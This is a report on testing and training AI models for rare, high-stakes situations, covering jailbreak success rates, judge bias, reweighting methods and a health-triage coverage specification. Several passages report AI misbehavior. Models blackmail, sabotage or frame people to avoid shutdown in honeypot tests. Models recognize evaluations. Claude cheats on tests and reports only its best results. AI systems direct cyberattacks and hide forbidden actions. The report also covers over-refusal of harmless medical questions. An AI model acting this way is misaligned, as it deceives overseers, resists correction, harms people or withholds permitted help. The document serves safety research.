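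To see how much repetition alone could achieve, the researchers sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. They tried each request 50 times at a setting that makes responses highly random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, with a similar number of tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks succeeded on about 88% of the requests, and many of the others on less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many elaborate jailbreaks are no better than repeating the plain request.

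The choice of requests also affects the measured success rate. For the 160 requests, the original study reported success rates of 31% to 52% without any jailbreak, depending on the model. Some of these "successes" were ordinary answers to harmless questions.

Finally, the judge may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true success rate and the judge is equally accurate on both. The judge's error rates below follow from their figures:

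| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses that the judge detects | 76% | 90% |
| Safe responses that the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks much less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily. In practice, for example, two common types of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of behaving safely for harm. Some jailbreaks also make the model write nonsense, which a judge may count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method, and stating exactly what counts as success.

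An attack with a high success rate may still be a poor test, because it may work nearly as well on safe models. Kaur calculates that if an attack succeeds 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 85% on a safer one, five failed attempts in a row are only about 7.6 times as likely with the safer model. If the rates are 90% and 10%, a single failed attempt is stronger evidence, since it is 9 times as likely with the safer model.

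Red teaming is useful even when its results can't be compared. A harmful response that testers can reproduce proves that the model can produce it, and a developer can start fixing the problem without knowing how common it is.

### Are the cases realistic?

Constructed cases can be implausible, like the test patients whose breathing nearly stopped while every other vital sign stayed normal. A failure on such a case may still reveal a flaw in the model, but it is weak evidence about what would happen to real people. Bloom's judge can rate how unrealistic each transcript is, so that testers can remove the least realistic ones. But Bloom only simulates users and tools, so it cannot show how a model behaves when its actions have real consequences.

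Generated cases can also be too alike. Bloom has a diversity setting that controls what share of its scenarios are new rather than variations. At a setting of 0.2, a test of 50 cases has ten separate scenarios with five versions of each. Some scenarios almost always bring out the behavior and others almost never do, so five versions of one scenario provide much less information than five separate scenarios. A report that gives only the number of cases doesn't show how many separate scenarios were tested.

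The hardest problem to fix may be that models recognize tests. When Gupta and colleagues ran their four tests in 2025, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4, of the 16 models, repeatedly showed signs of suspecting an evaluation. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases.

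A model can consider that it might be in a test without being sure of it, and the figure does not show that the model behaved better as a result. But it makes good behavior in such a test less reassuring, and some evidence links suspicion to good behavior. When Gupta and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for favoring itself, it did so less often in transcripts where it seemed aware of the test. Removing transcripts that were unrealistic or invalid, or that showed this awareness, slightly raised the elicitation rate. This is only a correlation, because the scenarios the model seemed to recognize as tests may also have been worse at bringing out the behavior.

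Removing transcripts in which the model suspects a test works only if there are few of them. If a model suspected a test in 96% of 1,000 cases, only 40 would remain. With no failures in those 40, the failure rate could still be as high as 7%, compared with 0.3% if there were no failures in the full 1,000. The 40 would probably also be atypical, since they would be the cases that aroused no suspicion. A model might also suspect a test without mentioning it.

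Starting from real conversations can make test cases more realistic. In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as it did real ones. Inserting a rare hazard into a real conversation might preserve some of this realism, but less of the original remains as the tester changes more of it.

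## What must safety training data contain for a model to behave well in rare situations?

Developers can use the rare, dangerous cases they collect or write for training as well as testing. Simply adding these cases to the training data may achieve little, because standard training minimizes average loss, and a few hundred emergencies hardly affect an average over millions of examples. Developers can give the cases more influence, but the methods for doing so have side effects and sometimes stop working. Researchers have also recently tested whether a model must see a kind of emergency in training or can learn how to behave in one from other material.

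### How an average neglects rare cases

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the right answer. The usual goal is the lowest average loss over all examples. Divided into strata, that average is

average loss = Σₛ wₛ × Lₛ

where wₛ is a stratum's share of the examples and Lₛ is the average loss on it. If emergencies make up 0.1% of the examples, they have 0.1% of the weight.

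A common loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Suppose emergencies make up one in 1,000 examples and q is 90% on every example. A change that raises q to 90.9% on routine cases lowers their loss by about 0.01. The probability of the right answer in an emergency could then fall from 90% to about one in 23,000 without raising the average loss. Real training seldom forces such an extreme trade, since a large model can often learn both kinds of case, but when it does, the average loss provides almost no protection against failures in emergencies.

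Training misses rare outputs for a different reason. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a second program scores them, and training makes low-scoring responses less likely. Training can directly correct a harmful response only if the model produces it. If a harmful response appears once in 10,000 responses, 100,000 training responses will include it about ten times. Once training has reduced the rate to one in a million, the next 100,000 responses probably won't include it at all.

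Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, showed this with a very small model that continued the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The outputs were so short that the team could calculate the exact probability of a bad one, usually a swear word. Standard training lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. The team's method trains a second model to keep finding bad outputs, much like the proposal model in importance sampling, and trains the first model to produce them less often. This method reached a much lower probability than standard training, with nearly the same average score.

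### Three ways to give rare cases more weight

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight ω:

reweighted loss = (1/n) × Σᵢ ωᵢ × ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Developers usually make ω inversely proportional to how common the example's group is. If emergencies are 0.1% of the data, each one then counts 999 times as much as a routine case, and the two groups have equal weight overall. A developer could also set ω to the harm that a failure would do, which would make the objective resemble expected harm.

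Worst-group training, or Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), ignores the average and minimizes the loss on whichever group is currently doing worst:

worst-group loss = max over groups g of L_g

Someone has to define the groups in advance and label every training example.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, needs no groups. It is the average loss over the worst share α of cases, as *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) defines it. A standard formula makes it possible to calculate CVaR without sorting the cases:

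CVaR = min over η of [η + (1/α) × average of max(ℓ − η, 0)]

The number η is a threshold. Only losses above it count in the second term, and dividing by α magnifies them. When α is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average loss.

Two hypothetical models illustrate how these objectives would rank models when emergencies are 0.1% of the data. Model A has a loss of 0.10 on every routine case and 3.0 on every emergency. Model B has a loss of 0.12 on routine cases and 0.5 on emergencies.

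| Objective | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.103 | 0.120 | A |
| Equal weight for each group | 1.55 | 0.31 | B |
| Worst group | 3.0 | 0.5 | B |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.39 | 0.16 | B |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.115 | 0.122 | A |

The last row shows that CVaR protects emergencies only if α is small enough. But a small α makes training unstable, because models learn from small batches. A batch of 64 contains on average less than one case from the worst 1%, so the CVaR estimate varies greatly between batches. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* therefore starts with the ordinary average and gradually draws more of the difficult examples. CVaR also cannot distinguish a dangerous case from a mislabeled one if both have a high loss.

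Researchers have since applied CVaR to language models, for example in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), which reports less harmful output than with standard training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that very safe responses can offset harmful ones in an average. They also argue that no single α suits every use, since the caution that medical advice requires would make a model less helpful for creative writing. They trained one model that lets the user choose α after training, and it performed about as well as models trained separately for each α.

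A training objective that takes the worst share of responses to each prompt and then averages over the prompts addresses rare outputs, but not rare inputs. If messages about overdoses make up 0.1% of the prompts, they still get 0.1% of the weight. A developer who wants to protect against both rare bad responses and failures on rare prompts would also have to sample the rare prompts more often.

### Why heavier weights can stop working

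Importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on selected examples, often fails in large neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) showed that weights affect a network early in training, but that the effect fades with further passes over the data if the network can classify every training example correctly. By then the loss is close to zero on every example, so even multiplying it by 999 changes little.

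Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found the same problem with Group DRO. One of their tasks was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds usually appeared against water in the training photographs, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs showed one on land, so a model could do well on average by looking at the background. A second task was to recognize hair color in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the smallest group. The third was to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. This table gives the accuracy on the worst group in new data:

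| Task | Average loss, full training | Group DRO, full training | Average loss, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair color | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After full training, Group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. The models correctly classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples, but what they had learned did not work on new examples from that group. Stopping early kept the models from fitting all their training data, and Group DRO then gave priority to the worst group. Stopping early without Group DRO did not help, and it made results on the bird task much worse.

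The improvement came with lower overall accuracy. On hair color, accuracy over all photographs fell from 94.8% with ordinary training to 91.8% with Group DRO and early stopping, so the total number of errors rose by more than half. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs. If they were the worst group under both methods and equally common in the test, the model made about eight more errors on other people for each error it avoided on a blond man. That isn't worthwhile for hair color, but it would be for a health assistant if the avoided errors were missed overdoses and the extra ones were unnecessary cautions.

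*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that for certain very large networks, a broad class of methods that includes reweighting and forms of Group DRO does no better than training on average loss. Restricting the model helps only if it makes the model noticeably worse on its own training data.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the early phase of training in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four kinds of image, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. With ordinary training, the network could tell the common kinds apart by step 40, but the rare kinds only by step 183. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both methods eventually reach the same result. Without weights, the ratio of the time needed to tell rare kinds apart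 to the time needed for common ones grows with the square root of the imbalance. At 999 to one, the rare kinds would take about 32 times as long.

A remedy that needs less compute is to train a model normally and then retrain only its last layer on separate data that the network has not already fitted and that has a better balance of groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) describes this as an attractive improvement over average-loss training. More varied examples may also succeed where heavier weighting fails, since giving 56 photographs more weight does not add new ones.

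These results come mostly from models that sort inputs into a few classes. A language model trained only once on most of its text is less likely to fit that text perfectly. But the limit could well apply when a developer trains one repeatedly on a small set of safety examples.

### Must a developer list every rare case?

No list of emergencies can be complete, so it matters whether good behavior carries over to situations that were not in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated this at Anthropic, which had found the year before that AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It used three such dilemmas, called honeypots because they tempt a model to misbehave. They gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime.

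The researchers traced the misbehavior to a gap in coverage. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, while in the honeypots the model acted on its own with software tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar setting falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

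The team first tried training on similar cases. They generated thousands of new honeypots and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misbehavior on the three tests only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with instructions to think carefully about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. Training on these answers, which explained why the model was refusing to misbehave, reduced the rate to about 3%.

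The most efficient data looked much less like the tests. In the "difficult advice" set, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model what to do. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks how far automated defenses should go without human approval. The model discusses the risks and suggests ways to speed up decisions, but does not name a figure.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
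|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set matched the larger honeypot set with one twenty-eighth of the data. It also gave the best overall result on an automated audit that covers a much wider range of misbehavior. Training on honeypots nearly eliminated misbehavior on the tests but did not reduce it on such audits.

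Before training, Claude compared each piece of advice with its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and act, and rewrote the advice to fit. Without this step, training on the same kind of advice left misbehavior at 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for training on carefully reasoned answers than for training on any particular kind of question.

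Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 19% can't be compared with the 1% in the table because the starting rate and the test were different. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding unused software tools to ordinary safety chats also helped a little, probably because it made the training situations more varied.

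All of this evidence comes from one company's models, and three honeypots and an audit cover only a small part of what can go wrong. The model had also presumably learned that blackmail is wrong, and needed to apply that knowledge in a new setting. Principles are less likely to supply missing facts. For example, the hospital mortality models trained on few cases of high fever could not have derived from general rules that a high fever is dangerous.

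### Evidence that points the other way

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to fix ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, in smaller models, one failure at a time. According to Anthropic's summary, its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best ones also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during the research, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

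This result may differ from the honeypot result because each method had to improve several public tests of the same failure at once, typically three to five, whereas the synthetic honeypots all had a similar structure. A fix that suited only one style of question would have scored badly across those tests. Chen and colleagues' results show that a fix can carry over to new tests of an already defined failure, but not that it carries over to other failures. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a test.

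Other work at Anthropic gives reason for caution. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the company increasingly needs to study models' internal workings to understand misaligned behavior and to anticipate how training will affect their alignment. The update mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

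These incidents are consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that the good behavior taught by some kinds of training data carried over well to new situations, but says such data are not enough on their own to align a model. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model trained on explanations of good principles will behave well in situations unlike its training data, and has to test it in such situations.

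### What too many dangerous cases can do

A model that sees many dangerous requests in training may start to refuse harmless ones. In an extreme case, the first models that Schwarzer and Niekum trained on toxic prompts lost the ability to answer ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that damaged a fixed set of abilities, but Anthropic acknowledges that abilities outside that set may have suffered.

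Refusals do the most damage when they fall on requests that resemble dangerous ones. In the invented example of a health assistant, 20 mishandled overdoses a day caused 200,000 units of harm. The assistant also received 9,900 questions a day about normal doses, and each one it failed to answer properly caused 50 units of harm. If new training fixed every overdose failure but made the assistant refuse 41% of the dose questions, the total harm would be about the same. Those refusals would affect only 0.4% of all requests, so they could be easy to miss in an overall refusal rate.

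The training set needs harmless cases that look dangerous, such as a question about the maximum safe dose of a medicine, along with good answers. The example responses to dangerous cases should also include more than refusals. Someone who has taken an overdose needs to know what to do, and a model that has learned only to refuse will not tell them.

Oversampling also distorts a model's estimate of how common danger is. Suppose emergencies are 0.1% of real messages but half of the training set. The model learns to expect an emergency half the time, so its probabilities are too high in use. A developer can correct them with the odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

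real odds = model's odds × (odds of an emergency in use ÷ odds in training)

If the model puts the probability of an emergency at 90%, its odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.001/0.999 gives odds of about 0.009, so the real probability is about 0.9%.

The uncorrected model could still make good decisions. If missing an emergency is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, raising the alarm is worthwhile whenever the real probability is above about 0.1%, which is very close to where this model's estimate reaches 50%. Oversampling can thus produce sensible alarms but misleading probabilities. A doctor who reads "90%" on a screen needs the corrected figure. A chatbot's free-text advice has no single number to correct, so its developer would have to count false alarms on a representative sample.

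### When test cases leak into training

Once a developer trains a model on a test's cases, a good score no longer shows how the model will handle new cases. Training on close variations has much the same effect. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, its blackmail rate on the test fell to nearly zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

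Public tests can also leak into training data by accident, since that data includes much of the internet. Kutasov and colleagues guarded against this by experimenting on models whose original training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Tests can also leak through automated researchers. Anthropic had learned that Claude sometimes cheats by extracting a test's answers from a remote server or reporting only its best results. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%) from Chen and colleagues' project.

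A test also loses value when a developer uses it repeatedly to choose between training sets, even if none of its cases enter the training data. Suppose 20 different training sets all leave a model with a true failure rate of 15%. On a test of 100 cases, the luckiest of the 20 models would typically fail about 9% of the cases, and the developer might conclude that its training set had reduced failures. A second test, used only on the chosen model, would probably show a failure rate of about 15%.

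### Dividing scarce cases between training and testing

Training examples need good answers, preferably with reasons, because the model learns from them, while a test case needs only a reliable way to tell a good response from a bad one. The training set may include stories and advice that look nothing like the emergencies that worry the developer, and it does not have to match real use or contain each kind of case in a known proportion. A test set does need known proportions if it is used to estimate a failure rate, and its cases should differ from the training data in situation as well as wording.

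The training and test sets also need different numbers of cases. In one of Anthropic's experiments, just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public data, closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. If a model passed a test of 2,000 independent cases with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 0.15%, and cases built from a few templates would provide much weaker evidence.

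When real emergencies are scarce, developers have reason to keep most of them for testing. Suppose experts have verified 400 overdose messages. If a developer trains a model on 300 and it handles the other 100 correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 3%. If the developer trains on 100 and the model handles the other 300 correctly, that upper limit falls to 1%. Synthetic cases and well-reasoned advice can replace some of the missing training examples, although a model that lacks basic medical facts may need more of the real ones.

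## How could a coverage requirement for high-stakes cases be written?

A developer who has set aside verified emergency cases for testing still needs a rule for which kinds to include and how many of each. The specification below is an invented example for a health triage assistant, software that tells users how urgently they need care. Doctors would have to check the specification's medical content.

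| Part | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard list | Every condition for which a day's delay could kill or disable, with a source for each entry |
| Strata | Each hazard, divided by the severity of a mistake and by which warning signs are missing |
| Required combinations | Each hazard with a user who plays it down, with missing facts, and inside an unrelated request |
| Minimum count | 2,995 emergencies in the mix that users report, plus extra cases until every hazard has 300 |
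| Out-of-range inputs | A stated response to each kind: ask, refer, decline or stop |
| Representative sample | 100,000 recent conversations picked at random, with separate results |
| Updates | A review after a serious incident, a new model or tool, or a marked change in use |

### Hazards and strata

Records of past mistakes are a good source for the hazard list. *Diagnostic error in the emergency department* examined national reports of patient-safety incidents, 128 of which described severe harm or death. Of those 128, 18 involved abdominal aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst), 15 involved bleeding inside the skull, and eight involved blood clots in the lungs. These three conditions account for only about a third of the 128, so a short list of well-known emergencies would leave out most of the harmful errors. Doctors also miss some conditions far more often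 than others. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites miss rates of 2.2% for heart attacks and 62.1% for spinal abscesses.

Users describe symptoms, not diagnoses, so the list should also include warning signs. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) sorts warning signs into groups that a developer could reuse, such as dangerous vital signs, vague complaints like "feeling unwell", and injuries from a fall from a height or a high-speed car crash.

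Each hazard needs separate strata for the different ways it can present. *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* reports on a registry of 3,501 heart-attack patients, of whom almost 40% had no typical chest pain and 4.8% had no pain in the chest or upper abdomen. A test with 100 heart attacks in the same proportions would include about five with no pain in either place. If the assistant handled all five correctly, its failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 45%. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026) discourages calling such symptoms "atypical", because the label is more often applied to women's symptoms and may delay diagnosis. A specification can instead name the missing symptom, as in "heart attack without chest pain".

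Dividing cases by severity takes medical judgment, because death rates can mislead. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* used an earlier emergency visit as a sign that doctors might have missed a condition. Heart attack and stroke patients with such a visit were more likely to die within 30 days, but patients with spontaneous bleeding in the brain were less likely to (31.5%, compared with 37.5% for those without an earlier visit). The patients with an earlier visit probably had milder bleeds, since missing a bleed would not improve a patient's chances.

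Experts can agree when they rate the severity of errors. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) had two urologists rate 900 chatbot responses from 0 (no error) to 3 (dangerous). The urologists' agreement was 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

The same study shows why a coverage requirement should also include harmless look-alikes for every hazard. Cai and colleagues wrote 50 cases, 25 of them emergencies, in ten categories. Each category included both emergencies and borderline cases that did not need immediate care. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency room would have missed no emergencies but sent 25 people there unnecessarily.

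### Required combinations

Some failures appear only when an emergency coincides with another factor, such as the user's behavior. In *SIM-UT* (2026), triage chatbots correctly identified emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, then withdrew their advice when a simulated user played the symptoms down without adding medical information. In tests for a deployment in Kenya, the advice remained in place in only two of nine such scenarios before revisions, and in all nine afterward. The specification therefore requires each hazard to appear in a conversation where the user plays it down in a later message.

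*PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that health agents reliably escalated obvious emergencies but tended to judge symptoms one at a time, which can make them miss the danger of several mild symptoms together. This happened most when the user wanted something routine, such as a prescription refill. A coverage requirement could therefore include a refill request that mentions, in passing, two or three symptoms of a serious drug reaction.

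### What should the assistant do with out-of-range inputs?

A test can only mark a response as right or wrong if the specification states what the assistant should do.

| Input | Expected behavior |
|---|---|
| "I feel dizzy", with no other details | Ask for the missing facts, and briefly say when to call an ambulance |
| A sick newborn, when the assistant is for adults | Refer the parent to urgent care for children |
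| A photograph of an X-ray, which the assistant cannot interpret | Decline to interpret it, and say who can |
| Messages that become confused partway through | Stop the automated questions, tell the user to get emergency help, and alert a person |

Current models often fail to ask for missing information before giving advice. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patient messages from 123 test cases, with a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about the next action. When the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses did so. The models often recommended care before they had the facts. One response to the dizziness message gave self-care advice and a long list of emergency signs before its questions, so a dizzy person might never read the questions.

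A developer can restrict what the assistant may write in response to high-risk messages. *MATRI* (2026), a maternal-health assistant, answers these messages with templates that experts wrote. It chooses the template by the stage of pregnancy or motherhood, the kind of risk and its severity.

Experts also need rules for labeling cases. The annotators in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) labeled each message by its most severe sign and chose the more urgent of two neighboring levels when both seemed to fit. The doctors who disagreed about the asthma attack in the ChatGPT Health study might have agreed on one answer before the test if they had used such a rule.

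### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the developer wants serious harm to occur in fewer than one conversation per million, and such harm can arise only in emergencies, which make up 0.1% of conversations. A million conversations include 1,000 emergencies, so the model must cause serious harm in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies.

The number of cases follows from the equation behind the rule of three, solved for n instead of p. If a system at the tolerated failure rate p should have at most a 5% chance of passing without a failure, the number of independent cases must be

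n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, the developer must test 2,995 emergencies without a failure. If it samples conversations at random instead, p is one in a million and it needs about 3 million conversations. About 3,000 of those would be emergencies, so testing only emergencies avoids the other 2,997,000 conversations.

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, make the same calculation for ordinary software. If a program can fail only on a share w of its inputs, testing only those inputs reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 1/w. They can prove mathematically that the program works on all other inputs. The developer of a health assistant has no such proof for everyday questions and has to assume that these questions cannot lead to serious harm.

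Current medical tests are much smaller. Four of the six chatbots in the urology study sent every emergency to the emergency room, but the study included only 25 emergencies. The upper bound on each one's failure rate is therefore 11%, even if the cases were independent and typical of real ones.

A rule that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. Suppose an assistant fails in one emergency in 10,000, which is ten times better than required. It still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 cases and being rejected. If the rule allows one failure, that chance of rejection falls to 8%, but the test needs about 4,740 cases to give the same assurance. The developer must choose the number of allowed failures before the test.

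The 5% is a convention. Kaur instead derives the number of cases from how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a model fails in either one in 1,000 emergencies or half as many, and both rates seem equally likely at first. If releasing the model with the higher rate would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying it with the lower rate, the developer needs 9,204 cases without a failure before releasing it.

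The figure of 2,995 also assumes that the developer knows how common emergencies are, that the cases are independent, and that the judge catches every failure. Small departures from these assumptions raise it:

| Departure | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Emergencies are 0.12% of conversations | about 3,600 |
| The judge catches only 80% of failures | about 3,740 |
| Cases come in groups of ten variations, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group | about 5,700 |

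The representative sample can show how common emergencies are. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 100 emergencies, which is enough to estimate their share to within about 20%. The last row of the table divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation. Kaur recommends this standard correction as an approximation.

No formula can correct for unrealistic test cases. Kaur notes that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the test cases to real ones. When Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages, the requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the messages. Those requests imitate attackers' messages, so they need not resemble ordinary use, but invented emergencies should resemble what frightened people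 write. Doctors could check this by comparing the invented messages with real ones from the representative sample.

### Which strata should get more cases?

The minimum count is for a pass-or-fail decision. A developer who wants the most precise estimate of expected harm from a fixed number of cases needs another rule. For each stratum h, let w be its share of conversations, s the harm that a failure does, p the failure rate and n the number of test cases. The estimated harm per conversation is

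estimated harm = Σₕ wₕ × sₕ × p̂ₕ

where p̂ₕ is the failure rate in the test. The variance of a failure rate measured on n cases is p(1 − p)/n, so the variance of the whole estimate is

variance = Σₕ wₕ² × sₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

One more case in stratum h lowers the variance by about wₕ²sₕ²pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ². At the best allocation this reduction is equal in all strata, because otherwise the developer could improve the estimate by moving a case from one stratum to another. Setting the reductions equal and taking square roots gives

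nₕ ∝ wₕ × sₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

where ∝ means "in proportion to". This is a version of Neyman allocation, which dates from 1934. The usual form, as Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, describe it, multiplies a stratum's size by the standard deviation of its outcomes. The factor s appears here because the outcome is harm.

In the earlier two-group example, emergencies were 0.1% of use, failed 20% of the time and did 1,000 units of harm per failure, while routine cases failed 1% of the time and did one unit. The formula gives

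- routine cases: 0.999 × 1 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.1
- emergencies: 0.001 × 1,000 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4

Emergencies therefore get about 80% of the cases. With 10,000 cases, the estimate of expected harm would have a relative error of about 2.4%. A random sample of the same size would have a relative error of 67%, and would need about 8 million cases to reach 2.4%.

If emergencies cost more to test than routine cases, Morikawa and colleagues divide each stratum's weight by the square root of its cost per case. If each emergency case cost four times as much as a routine one, emergencies would get 67% of the cases.

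### Recovering the rate in real use

Suppose the test has 8,000 emergencies with 1,600 failures and 2,000 routine cases with 20. The raw failure rate is 16.2%, which describes the test and not the assistant's real use. To recover the real rate, the developer weights each stratum's rate by its share of conversations:

0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 1% = 1.019%

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that such an estimate is unbiased for any choice of strata, as long as each stratum has at least one case and the tester samples at random within it. If the cases are invented, the result is reliable only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

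The reweighted figure has a relative error of about 22%, compared with 10% for a random sample of 10,000, because nearly all of it depends on the 2,000 routine cases. A design that measures harm very well can still give an imprecise estimate of everyday reliability, which is one reason to keep a representative sample as well.

### When the allocation formula goes wrong

The formula depends on failure rates that the developer does not yet know. If a small pilot finds no failures in a stratum, the formula assigns that stratum no further cases. Morikawa and colleagues found that methods relying on small pilots could have errors more than ten times as large as those of the best allocation. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), an automatic scorer had near-total confidence about the answers in one stratum. The formula therefore cut that stratum's human labels from 25 to five, although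 the stratum still contributed substantial uncertainty.

A similar problem arises when training succeeds. If it lowers the emergency failure rate from 20% to one in 1,000, the formula reduces the emergencies' share to 24%, or about 2,400 cases in 10,000. That is too few to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. The developer should therefore meet the minimum count first and use the formula only for the remaining cases.

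*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) shows that the best design for estimating an average can be a bad one for making a decision. The paper tests whether an update made a model better or worse, using an automated judge to choose which answers people should check. Neyman allocation, the best design for estimating an average, rarely chose answers the judge was confident about. But a confident judge can be badly wrong, and the test cannot reach a firm conclusion while that possibility remains open. In simulations, Neyman allocation needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The paper's proposed method checks each answer at least in proportion to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction.

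### Who decides how bad a failure is?

People will disagree about the severity weights. The minimum count mostly avoids this problem, because people only have to agree on which failures are serious and how many are tolerable. Changing the weights affects the allocation a lot, but affects the precision of the result much less. The table shows the two-group example with 10,000 total cases and different values for the harm of a failed emergency.

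| Harm per failed emergency | Best share for emergencies | Relative error, best share | Relative error, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With two strata, splitting the test cases equally never gives a standard error more than about 41% above the lowest possible. A committee that cannot agree on the weights could therefore split the cases equally and report the failure rate in each stratum, so that readers can apply their own weights. But no choice of test cases can settle which row is right, and the estimate of total harm is still about seven times as high in the second row as in the first, and almost ten times as high in the third as in the second.

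Reporting a separate error rate for high-risk cases is useful even without weighting them more heavily. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of respiratory questions, Grok 4.1 underestimated urgency in 13.3% of all responses but 22% of the high-risk ones.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

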